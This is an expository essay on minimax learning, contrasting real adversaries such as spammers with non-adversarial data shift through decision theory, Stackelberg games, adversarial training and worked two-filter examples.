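# Minimax learning against real adversaries and against nature

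## Two kinds of opponent in worst-case learning

Minimax learning is a way of choosing a model, such as a classifier, by its worst-case performance. The designer specifies a set of conditions that the model might meet, finds the condition under which each candidate model performs worst, and picks the candidate whose worst performance is best. Statisticians adopted the idea from game theory around 1950, and engineers now apply it to tasks that have little else in common.

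Spam filtering is one such task. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early statistical filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up the incriminating ones with punctuation. Once the filters caught up, the spammers found new tricks. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents a classifier trained to withstand some of this tampering. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Training looks for the weights that give the smallest total loss after removing from each message the K words that do most to get it classified correctly. A filter that depends on three or four giveaway words does very badly when those words are removed, so training spreads the weight over many words.

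In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) worked with 1,530 chest CT scans from four hospitals and trained a model to detect COVID-19. Hospitals differ in their scanners and imaging protocols, and a model that does well on average can still fail at one of them, so the team aimed to reduce the loss at the worst hospital. Their program keeps a weight for each hospital, all equal at the start. After each small batch of scans, it multiplies a hospital's weight by exp(0.01 × the loss there) and rescales the weights to sum to one. The model then learns from the weighted total of the losses, in which the hospitals it handles badly count for more and more.

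Spammers want to get past the filter. Nobody at the four hospitals bought a scanner in order to raise the model's error rate.

A shift in the data can badly hurt a model's performance even when no adversary chose it. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five models on digitised US mammograms and tested them on images from China, India and the UK. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with cancer above a random one without. The models scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on held-out US images, and each lost between 0.165 and 0.320 on the images from abroad. These losses are probably towards the high end, since a pooled review of 89 radiology studies, cited in the paper, put the median loss of AUC at outside sites near 0.03. A designer preparing for the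 worst shift may therefore choose quite a different model from one preparing for the typical shift.

### The formula that both learners minimise

Call whoever chooses the model the learner. The loss $\ell(\theta, Z)$ is a number that the learner wants small, such as the cost of the errors that model $\theta$ makes on data $Z$. A distribution $P$ states how often each kind of data turns up, and the expected loss is the average loss under that distribution. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions over which the learner takes the worst case. Minimax learning then solves

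$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(\theta, Z)\right].$$

For each model, the formula finds the largest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{U}$, then selects the model for which this worst-case loss is smallest. For the CT scans, $\mathcal{U}$ has four members, one per hospital. For the spam filter, it contains every version of the training mail with up to K words missing from each message.

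Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey research on this formula for sets of distributions consistent with what the learner knows, often those close to the observed data. They call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". This is a convenient name for a calculation, but it suggests that nature is an agent trying to solve a problem.

The mathematics is the same for both learners, and the literature has often failed to distinguish them. Globerson and Roweis motivate their method with both spam vocabulary that changes quickly and a digital camera whose pixels die over the years. They describe both as a "two player game" between the builder of the classifier and a "feature removal mechanism". They assume the worst case because a model of random deletion might be wrong, and because they then don't have to model the deletion at all. This argument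 rests on ignorance of how features are deleted, so it applies to dead pixels as well as to spammers. Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), in *Dataset Shift*, likewise put a change of lighting between laboratory and field under the same heading as spammers who reword their messages to evade a filter.

Dalvi and colleagues distinguished adversarial change from drift. They pointed out that methods for drifting data let the source of the data change over time, but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Spam changes in response to the filter, whereas pixels fail regardless of the classifier.

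### Games with and without a second player

In a zero-sum game, one party's gain equals the other's loss. If a spammer gained exactly what the filter's owner lost, the minimax formula would describe their contest directly, with the owner choosing $\theta$ and the spammer choosing $P$.

Statisticians use the same model when there is no spammer. *Statistical game* (Lyapunov), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, defines such a game as a zero-sum contest between a statistician and nature, in which nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. It credits the first systematic treatment to Abraham Wald, who approached statistical problems as if nature were playing against the statistician. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared several rules for making such decisions and gave these problems the name they still have.

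Nature here means whatever settles the unknown facts without regard to the learner's loss, so the payoff that a zero-sum game assigns to it is fictional. Szép and Forgó (1985) point out in *Games against nature* that often one of the players is not a conscious individual with preferences and objectives of its own, and the others then cannot count on it to behave rationally. The worst case is the one to expect from an enemy because the enemy is rational and hostile. Without that rational hostility, the adversary is fictitious, an imagined opponent used to write down a worst case that nobody is choosing. The hospital weights in the CT program are an adversary of this sort. They are a few lines of code designed to raise the loss during training, and they have no counterpart once the model is in use.

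### Two filters

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a learner has to install one of two spam filters. Filter A checks for stock phrases and filter B checks links. Under distribution 1 most spam uses the stock phrases, and under distribution 2 most uses links instead. The table gives each filter's expected loss under each distribution, in arbitrary units.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Worst case |
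|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Filter B | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The minimax choice is B, since 30 is less than 40.

Expected utility is the rule of choosing the act with the best probability-weighted outcome, given one's beliefs. Let $p$ be the probability of distribution 2, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever filter the learner installs. Then

- filter A has an expected loss of $10(1-p) + 40p = 10 + 30p$,
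- filter B has an expected loss of $30(1-p) + 20p = 30 - 10p$.

A and B are equal at $p = 0.5$, and A is better below that. If the learner knows that $p$ is 0.1, A has a loss of 13 and B has a loss of 29. The minimax rule still picks B because the rule does not use $p$.

Complete ignorance of $p$ does not obviously favor B either. The principle of insufficient reason, an old rule listed in *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, treats all contingencies as equally likely. Here that means $p = 0.5$, where both filters cost 25 and the learner has no reason to prefer either.

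Expected utility can accommodate the objection that an average hides how disastrous a loss of 40 is, because the learner's utility need not be linear in the loss. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, filter A does harm of 100 or 1,600 and filter B does harm of 900 or 400, so the point of indifference moves from $p = 0.5$ down to $p = 0.4$. An aversion to large losses therefore makes B attractive over a wider range of beliefs, but at $p = 0.1$ the expected harm is still 250 for A and 850 for B. The objection is no stronger if nobody has told the learner what $p$ is. Some people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion, but no single probability distribution can explain that preference.

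Globerson and Roweis ran an experiment similar to the comparison in this table. They generated artificial data in which one feature carried far more information than the rest, trained their minimax classifier and a standard one (a support vector machine), and then deleted the informative feature from the test data with varying probability. The standard classifier's error rose as deletion became more likely, while the minimax classifier's error stayed roughly constant, as intended. Whether that stability is worth having depends, as with the two filters, on how likely the deletion is.

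### What would make filter B the right choice

What would have to be true for a learner who maximises expected utility to install B?

With a single $p$ the answer is short: the learner must think distribution 2 more likely than not. But a single $p$ builds in the assumption that the data take no notice of the filter, which suits dying pixels and is doubtful for spam. Let $p_A$ be the probability of distribution 2 if the learner installs A, and $p_B$ its probability if the learner installs B. The expected losses become $10 + 30p_A$ and $30 - 10p_B$, and B is better exactly when

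$$3p_A + p_B > 2.$$

If $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$, filter A costs 31 and filter B costs 29. A learner who has installed B will see distribution 2 only a tenth of the time, and might conclude from the records that A would have cost 13. But A would have cost 31, because installing it would have changed the mail so that distribution 2 appeared 70% of the time.

So the learner needs a reason to hold beliefs that satisfy the inequality. The familiar story of an adversary supplies one, and it rests on five premises:

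1. Someone chooses the distribution.
2. That person wants the learner's loss to be high.
3. They know which model the learner has installed.
4. They are able to find the distribution that is worst for that model.
5. They can choose only from a set that the learner knows.

Security researchers routinely ask about most of these. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. NIST assumes that there is an attacker, which is reasonable in a document about security, but at the four hospitals that is in doubt.

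An opponent whose interests conflict with the learner's does not necessarily want the learner's loss to be high, so the game between them need not be zero-sum. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, when the filter blocks an innocent message, its owner loses but the spammer gains nothing. Each alteration to a message also has a cost for the spammer, who stops when the cost exceeds the benefit.

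NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, with a range of cases in between. It describes the white-box assumptions as very strong and says the main reason for making them is to let designers test a system against worst-case adversaries. Such a test does not require believing that real attackers have full knowledge. Other researchers treat that knowledge as part of the situation they are modelling. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, a 2026 paper, the learner commits to a predictor first, and the data provider then alters the data in response.

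An attacker who knows the model may still be unable to work out the most harmful reply. When the attacker can delete K words from each message, this is easy, because it only requires ranking the words by their contribution and deleting the top K. Globerson and Roweis also considered a variant in which the same words are deleted from all messages, and they found no efficient way to compute the worst case, even given the classifier and all the training data. In Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer must find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. But Dalvi and colleagues also gave a procedure that approximates the exact answer as closely as one likes, so the problem's hardness may be little protection in practice.

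The set of distributions must have some limit. Globerson and Roweis cap the number of deletions because an adversary free to delete every word would leave nothing to classify. But the choice of model can depend on where the designer sets the limit. If the table included a third distribution, under which filter A loses 45 and filter B loses 60, those losses would become the worst cases and the minimax rule would pick A, however unlikely the third distribution may be.

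## An attacker who sees the model before choosing

Suppose all five premises hold for the two spam filters. A spammer wants to maximize the owner's loss, can tell which filter is running, and can send either kind of spam. If the owner installs filter A, which looks for stock phrases, the spammer will send links and the loss will be 40. If the owner installs filter B, which checks links, the spammer will send stock phrases and the loss will be 30. The owner installs B because its loss is lower.

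The probability of distribution 2 is $p_A = 1$ if the owner installs filter A and $p_B = 0$ if the owner installs filter B. So $3p_A + p_B = 3$, which is more than the 2 required for B to have the higher expected utility. An owner who maximizes expected utility therefore installs B, which is also the minimax choice.

The argument works for any set of models. Write $L(\theta, P)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ under distribution $P$, and $\pi(P \mid \theta)$ for the probability, in the learner's opinion, that the data will follow $P$ if the learner deploys $\theta$. An expected-utility learner who simply wants a small loss picks the model that minimises

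$$\sum_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \pi(P \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, P).$$

Here the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is an attack budget, the list of things that the attacker is able to do. The attacker looks at $\theta$ and picks from this list a distribution $P^*(\theta)$ that makes the loss as large as possible. A learner who knows this gives $P^*(\theta)$ probability 1 and every other distribution probability 0, so only one term of the sum survives:

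$$L(\theta, P^*(\theta)) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} L(\theta, P).$$

Minimising the right-hand side over $\theta$ is minimax learning.

This derivation doesn't assume that the learner is cautious or dislikes unknown probabilities. Once the model is fixed, the learner knows which distribution the attacker will choose. The shape of the utility function doesn't matter either. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the owner compares 1,600 with 900 and still installs B. When the source of spam didn't respond to the model, the same change moved the point at which the owner was indifferent between the models.

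### Beliefs that depend on the model

The derivation depends on letting the probabilities vary with $\theta$. The best-known version of expected utility, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, does not obviously allow this. Savage separates acts from states of the world and attaches probabilities to states that the act does not affect. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the rule that people often use with this framework, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility given beliefs about external states only. If the owner of the filters treats the two distributions as the states, the same $p$ applies to both filters, and no single $p$ can represent a spammer who always sends what the installed filter misses.

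One repair is to change the theory. Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, and Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, counts it as an improvement on Savage's for exactly this reason. The other repair keeps Savage's theory and describes the states differently. Let a state be the spammer's rule for responding to a filter, which the owner's choice does not alter:

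| Spammer's rule | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Always send stock phrases | 10 | 30 |
| Always send links | 40 | 20 |
| Send what the installed filter misses | 40 | 30 |
| Send what the installed filter catches | 10 | 20 |

The owner is certain of the third row and picks B. Both repairs give the same answer. Installing a filter causes the spam to change, so the philosophical dispute about acts that are only evidence for a state doesn't arise.

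*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, writes the data distribution as a function $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the deployed model $\theta$. It matches this function to the follower's best action in a Stackelberg game from economics, in which a leader commits to an action and followers respond. Minimax learning is the special case in which $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is always the member of $\mathcal{U}$ that is worst for $\theta$.

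### Ellsberg's objection

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already used the idea of moving first to defend the worst-case rule, but in the zero-sum games they studied, neither player sees the other's choice. They suggested that a player should reason as if the opponent would choose second, knowing the player's choice. Daniel Ellsberg attacked this suggestion in 1956, and Michael Bacharach sided with him in 1987, in a passage that *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) quotes at length. Bacharach accepted that the rule follows from "rock-hard principles of decision under certainty" in the imagined game, but he added that "convincing reasons for A to assume that it obtains are missing", where A is the player who supposedly moves first.

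The objection succeeds against von Neumann and Morgenstern, because two players who turn over their cards at the same moment do not move in sequence. Treating them as if they did requires a separate justification. A deployed model is different because it stays in place while people study it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them and calculate the loss on any input before attacking. The developer cannot take the copies back. A thief who copies unpublished weights can do the same calculations, and the developer may never learn of the theft. If the weights stay secret, an attacker can still learn much of the same information by querying the model. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek did not assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to defeat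 it. They gave efficient procedures for reverse engineering linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps for insiders. They allow that assuming it can be useful when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to watch. They are right about perfect knowledge, but the derivation requires only that the attacker know the most damaging reply, which may take very little information. The spammer in the example can send two messages to his own account, one with stock phrases and one with links, and see which arrives.

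Even an unreliable test for identifying the filter may change which one is better. Suppose the spammer identifies the filter correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise sends the wrong kind of spam. Filter A then has an expected loss of $10 + 30q$ and filter B one of $20 + 10q$, so B is better when $q$ exceeds one half. The cut-off is one half only because of the losses chosen for this example.

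In deployment, the learner can sometimes choose after the attacker. An author of malicious software may have released it before a new detector came out and be unable to change the copies already in circulation. An owner may also replace a model faster than outsiders can probe it, and Rios Insua and colleagues list frequent retraining among the standard defences. If the spammer had to commit first, he would send links, the owner would install B, and the loss would be 20 instead of 30, so seeing the filter first is worth 10 to the spammer. When neither side sees the other's choice, Ellsberg's objection applies in full and the worst-case rule needs another argument.

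### From repeated replies to commitment

The literature on spam only later settled on a learner who commits first. Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a sequence of moves. The filter's owner first trains it as if nobody had tampered with the mail. The spammer, who knows the filter and assumes that its owner suspects nothing, then makes whatever changes are worth their cost. Finally, the owner builds the best filter against those changes. Dalvi and colleagues did not look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, because finding one was generally intractable and they thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent would play optimally.

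The filter in that game moves last, against a spammer who did not expect a reply. With the two filters, the owner would begin with A, see the links arrive, and switch to B. The loss would be 20 until the spammer noticed and adapted, and then 30. If the owner kept replying to the latest spam, the next switch would be back to A, and the two sides would keep switching forever.

Similar loops are still in use. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a defence-planning paper, optimises a placement against the current threats, then lets a simulated adversary shift its attacks towards the most exposed locations. It repeats these steps until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed. Applied to the two filters, with an adversary who always sees the choice, this procedure would not converge, and its answer after ten rounds would depend on where it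 began. An owner who anticipates the adversary's response to each filter only has to compare 40 with 30.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, wrote down that forward-looking calculation. Their learner commits to a model, the model becomes known, and a data generator then transforms the data at some cost to itself. They solve the game backwards. For each model they find the set $R(\theta)$ of replies that are best for the data generator, and the learner then solves

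$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in R(\theta)} L(\theta, P).$$

This formula resembles minimax learning, but its maximum is over a smaller set, which includes only what the data generator would want to do, whereas $\mathcal{U}$ includes everything it could do. When the data generator's gain equals the learner's loss, its best replies are the ones that increase that loss most, so the two formulas agree. Brückner and Scheffer considered this zero-sum case too pessimistic for many applications, and attackers with other aims need separate treatment.

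The remaining maximum deals with ties. The data generator may have several equally good replies, some worse for the learner than others, and Brückner and Scheffer guard against the worst. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) keep this pessimism but drop the common assumption that the adversary has only one best reply. They argue that the assumption restricts the adversary and that models trained without it are more resilient. In a zero-sum game, ties don't matter because all the best replies give the learner the same loss. In other games, guarding against the worst reply brings back a pessimism that the derivation had done without. If an attacker is indifferent between two replies, a learner maximizing expected utility would weigh them by their probabilities.

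One recent version of the game has a reply simple enough to write out. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, the learner predicts a number $w^{\top}x$ from a person's features $x$, and a data provider who has seen the weights $w$ alters the features to pull the prediction towards a target $z$. The provider pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance that the features move. After the best alteration the learner's prediction is

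$$\frac{w^{\top}x + \alpha z}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the provider's target. If the squared length of $w$ equals $\gamma$, the prediction lands halfway between the two. Larger weights let the provider move the prediction further with each unit of alteration, so a learner who foresees the reply has a reason to keep them small. The paper's own contribution is a fast solver that finds the best weights by repeating a few quick steps, even though two-level problems like this are NP-hard in general.

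### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered, within a budget, to raise its loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work usually starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

In the setup used by Mądry and colleagues, an image $x$ with correct label $y$ comes from an ordinary distribution $D$ that nobody is trying to influence. The attacker adds an alteration $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, which in their experiments limits how much each pixel can change. The attacker chooses $\delta$ separately for each image, so the maximum is inside the average. Taking the worst distribution that such alterations can produce would give the same number, so this is minimax learning with a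 particular limit on the attacker. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas back to Wald.

During training, a program has to play the attacker. It starts from a random alteration, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats the last two steps. The model then learns from the altered images, and the program attacks the updated model. In each round, the program attacks a model that is already fixed, as the derivation requires.

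A small value of the formula guarantees that hardly any allowed alteration will fool the model on images from $D$. It is harder to tell whether training has achieved a small value, because the program may miss the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attacker relying on the slope of the loss would do much better, but admitted that rare and much worse alterations might exist. Rios Insua and colleagues cite later evidence that defending against this attack alone does not fully protect a neural network.

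Their results also show roughly how much seeing the model helps an attacker. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, their best network classified 46% of images correctly when the attacker had full access to it, and more than 64% when the attacker had to prepare the alterations without that access. On handwritten digits, the figures were above 89% and above 95%. A learner who could be sure of secrecy would therefore face a noticeably weaker opponent.

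### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which the model will learn, so the attack comes before the model exists. But the attacker may know how the learner is going to train. In that case, the learner moves first by choosing a training procedure, which the attacker observes, and the derivation still holds with procedures in place of models.

Suppose nine people report a price as 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101 and 102. A learner can estimate the price by the average or by the median, the middle value, and both are 100. Now suppose an attacker knows which method the learner uses and can replace one report with any number up to 1,000. If the learner uses the average, the attacker can replace the 98 with 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 200. If the learner uses the median, the same replacement leaves the estimate at 100. A learner who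 expects an attack should compare how each method performs against the attack chosen to exploit it. Without an attacker, the average is often more precise, so choosing the median can mean losing some precision.

The argument fails if the attacker cannot anticipate the procedure. A learner who collects and inspects the data before deciding how to train has moved second. In many systems neither side always moves first, because the learner retrains on data that arrive after an earlier version is deployed. The April 2026 paper on Stackelberg prediction describes one such cycle, in which the provider sees the current predictor and alters the features, and the learner then retrains on the altered data.

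### An attacker who may not be there

The derivation gave the attacker's presence a probability of 1. Let $a$ be the probability that an observing attacker is present, and suppose that otherwise distribution 2 has a probability of 0.1, whichever filter is running. An attacker makes filter A cost 40 and filter B cost 30. Without one, A costs 13 and B costs 29. The expected losses are

- $40a + 13(1 - a) = 13 + 27a$ for filter A,
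- $30a + 29(1 - a) = 29 + a$ for filter B.

Filter B is better only when $a$ exceeds 16/26, or about 0.62. An owner who thinks there is a 50% chance of an attacker should install A, which has an expected loss of 26.5 compared with 29.5 for B, although an owner following the minimax rule would still choose B.

Filter B is a kind of insurance. Its loss is 16 higher than A's when there is no attacker and 10 lower when there is one, so the break-even probability of an attack is 16/(16 + 10), or about 0.62. This threshold falls if B's extra loss without an attacker is smaller. If distribution 2 had a probability of 0.4 without an attacker, A's loss would be 22 and B's 26, and the threshold would be about 0.29. It can fall much further when an attacker can do something that never happens by accident. If a deliberate attack raised A's loss to 400 and the other figures were as they were at first,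 B would be the better choice once $a$ passed about 0.04. Security engineers who prepare for unlikely attackers may therefore be reasoning well from large losses, without needing a worst-case rule.

The probability of an attack can depend on which model the owner installs, since an easy target may draw attackers. B's loss hardly changes under attack, so the choice between A and B depends almost entirely on how likely an attack would be if the owner installed A.

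For models in general, the learner minimises

$$(1 - a)\, L(\theta, P_0) + a \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} L(\theta, P),$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution that the data follow when nobody interferes. Setting $a = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $a = 1$ gives minimax learning. The same arithmetic covers an attacker who is certainly present but might not see the model, as long as the learner can say what such an attacker would do. The defence-planning paper has a setting for this, a probability between 0 and 1 that the adversary observes the defender's placement.

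The accuracy lost by guarding against the worst attack varies in practice. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace the single worst attack with a probability distribution over attacks. They prove that adversarial training is the limiting case in which all the probability is on one attack and the learner keeps a single estimate of the model's parameters. They trained networks to read handwritten digits under several regimes and measured accuracy on clean images and on images altered by a 50-step attack.

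| Training images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 96% | 6% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 84% | 58% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 67% |
| Several kinds of attack | 97% | 70% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks without noise | 87% | 14% |

Training only on attacked images did worse on both measures than training on an even mixture, so in this experiment the learner did not have to give up clean accuracy to gain robustness. Arce and colleagues treat the bottom row as standard adversarial training, and its 14% as a sign of the problem with assuming a single worst attack. That is rather unfair to the worst-case approach, because the attacks in that row took one step, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of many steps, which come much closer to the worst case. The experiment is better evidence for varying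 the training attacks than against minimax learning.

In some situations, no training method can avoid a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies classifiers that make few assumptions about the data, and measures their excess risk, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. It limits the ordinary excess risk and examines how small the excess risk under attack can then be. When the limit is very tight, relaxing it slightly does not improve the rate at which the risk under attack can shrink. In a middle range, relaxing the limit improves robustness, but beyond that range relaxing it further does not. For some sizes of attack, a classifier that learns at the best possible rate on ordinary data cannot also learn at the best possible rate under attack. These results describe rates over a class of problems,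 so they do not contradict the digits experiment. A learner facing this conflict still needs a value of $a$ to decide which rate to give up.

### Attackers of unknown strength

A learner who is sure that there is an attacker may still not know what the attacker can do. Let $\mathcal{U}_1, \mathcal{U}_2, \dots, \mathcal{U}_K$ be attack budgets of increasing size, each containing the one before, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the attacker has budget $\mathcal{U}_k$. An attacker with any of these budgets sees the model and does the worst that the budget allows. The expected loss is therefore

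$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_k} L(\theta, P).$$

This is an average of worst cases. Minimax learning over everything an attacker might conceivably do gives all the weight to the last term. The result is never less than the expected loss, because a larger budget never lowers the maximum. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves the corresponding result for its setting, that widening the set of possible disturbances cannot improve the worst-case utility of the best decision.

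In the example of the two filters, $p$ is 0.1 without interference, and an attacker with budget $b$ can raise or lower it by up to $b$, within the limits of 0 and 1. Suppose the owner assigns probability 0.5 to there being no attacker, 0.3 to an attacker with $b = 0.3$, and 0.2 to an attacker with $b = 0.9$.

| Budget | Probability | Worst loss, A | Worst loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 13 | 29 |
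| 0.3 | 0.3 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | | 21.1 | 29.5 |

Filter A is clearly better on average, although it does worse than B against the strongest attacker. An owner who planned only for the middle budget would also choose A. The owner would choose B only when planning for the largest budget.

Researchers sometimes use the largest budget without saying so. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sets out to derive the uncertainty set from the attacker's optimisation problem rather than choose it for the modeller's convenience. Each type of attacker $t$ can replace the usual distribution of harm $P$ with another distribution $Q$, at a penalty of $D(Q \parallel P)/\delta_t$. Here $D$ is relative entropy, which measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$, and a smaller $\delta_t$ means a larger penalty. If the attacker gives weight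 $\lambda_t$ to the harm, the best attack multiplies the probability of each outcome by $\exp(\lambda_t \delta_t \times \text{harm})$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If a harm of size 1 usually has a 10% chance of happening, an attacker with $\lambda_t \delta_t = 2$ would raise the chance to about 45%.

So far the derivation describes what each attacker would do. The paper then sets the size of a single uncertainty set to the largest $\lambda_t \delta_t$ among all the types, which does not follow from the attackers' behaviour. A rare but very capable type then makes the defender as cautious as if it were the only type. A defender with beliefs about the types would weight each type's best attack by that type's probability.

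Rios Insua and colleagues show how a defender could choose such weights. For a given model, the defender randomly draws goals and beliefs that the attacker might plausibly have, works out the best attack for an attacker who has them, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack is best is its probability given that model, which is the $\pi(P \mid \theta)$ of the derivation. If every simulated attacker wants only to maximise the learner's loss and has the same budget, every draw gives a worst case and the method reproduces minimax learning. If the draws differ only in budget, it reproduces the average of worst cases. The method is hard to apply because the defender has to put probabilities on the motives and resources of people who are trying to conceal them.

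## Opponents who choose without seeing the model

Now suppose the spammer must write the mail before finding out which filter is running, and the owner must install a filter before seeing the mail. Both know the table of losses, and the spammer still wants the owner's loss to be as high as possible. Installing A can no longer lead the spammer to use links, because the spammer won't know about A until the mail has gone out. The probability $p$ of distribution 2, under which most spam uses links, is therefore the same for both filters. As before, A has an expected loss of $10 + 30p$, B has an expected loss of $30 - 10p$, and A is better if $p$ is below one half.

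Knowing that the spammer is rational does not help the owner find $p$. An owner who expects stock phrases should install A. A rational spammer will send stock phrases if he expects B, and he may reasonably expect B if he thinks the owner expects links. The owner might well expect links, since a rational spammer sends links when he expects A, which brings the reasoning back to its starting point. This circle can repeat forever without ruling out any of these choices as irrational.

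A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Brandl and Brandt note that in a two-player game, common knowledge of rationality rules out only the actions removed by repeatedly deleting dominated ones. An action is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other side does. In this game no filter or kind of spam is dominated, so common knowledge of rationality rules out nothing.

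### An equilibrium at 25

No pair of definite choices is stable, for the same reason that the two sides kept switching when they took turns to reply. To find a Nash equilibrium, let the owner install A with probability $x$ and B otherwise. The expected loss is then

- $10x + 30(1-x) = 30 - 20x$ if the spammer sends stock phrases,
- $40x + 20(1-x) = 20 + 20x$ if he sends links.

Both are 25 at $x = 1/4$, and any other $x$ pushes one of them above 25. If the spammer sends each kind of spam half the time, the expected loss is 25 whichever filter the owner uses. So the owner can keep the expected loss to at most 25, the spammer can keep it to at least 25, and game theorists call 25 the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value.

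Letting the owner use a coin to choose a filter changes the minimax recommendation. Filter B had the lowest worst case, 30, when the owner had to pick one filter, but the mixture has a worst case of 25.

An owner who maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer this mixture to a single filter. At $p = 1/2$, filter A, filter B and every mixture of the two have an expected loss of 25, so an owner with the equilibrium belief may toss the coin but would do just as well to install A. At $p = 0.51$, the expected loss is 25.3 for A and 24.9 for B, so the mixture, still at 25, is slightly worse than B. Minimax play therefore maximizes expected utility only when the owner believes that $p$ is exactly $1/2$.

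In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger interpreted the equilibrium probabilities as beliefs, so neither player has to randomize. The 1/4 is the spammer's probability that the owner has installed A, and the 1/2 is the owner's probability that the mail will contain links. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that if two players know each other's payoffs, each other's beliefs about what the opponent will do, and each other's rationality, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. An owner could meet all these conditions and simply install A. It is also hard to see how the owner would learn the spammer's probability for A.

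### Attempts to derive minimax play

Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that the good way to play a zero-sum game is to secure its value. McClennen pointed out in 1976 that this does not follow from their axioms for expected utility, which concern an individual choosing among gambles. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo² Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, tried to supply the missing justification. They consider someone who ranks whole games, and they add an axiom about conflict to fairly standard axioms about preference. Under this axiom, removing some of the opponent's options cannot hurt the decision-maker, and removing some of the decision-maker's own options cannot help. They prove that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks games by their value.

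The proof is short for the two-filter game. Replacing both columns of the table with their average makes the owner's loss $(10+40)/2 = 25$ with filter A and $(30+20)/2 = 25$ with filter B, whatever the spammer sends. The spammer's choice no longer matters, so by the axiom the owner likes this game at least as well as the original. The original is therefore no better than a sure loss of 25. Replacing both rows of the original table with a blend of one part A to three parts B makes the loss $(10 + 90)/4 = 25$ for stock phrases and $(40 + 60)/4 = 25$ for links, whichever filter the owner installs. Now the owner's choice doesn't matter, so the original is no worse than a sure loss of 25. Together, the two bounds make the original game equivalent to a sure loss of 25.

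The problem is in the first half. An owner who puts $p$ at 0.1 would install A and value the original game at 13. Averaging the columns would raise that to 25, and this owner would rationally object. So the axiom excludes ordinary expected-utility maximisers who have firm beliefs about the spammer. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the decision-maker believes the opponent is hostile. They also admit in their closing remark that they have justified evaluating games by their value but have not shown that rationality implies minimax play.

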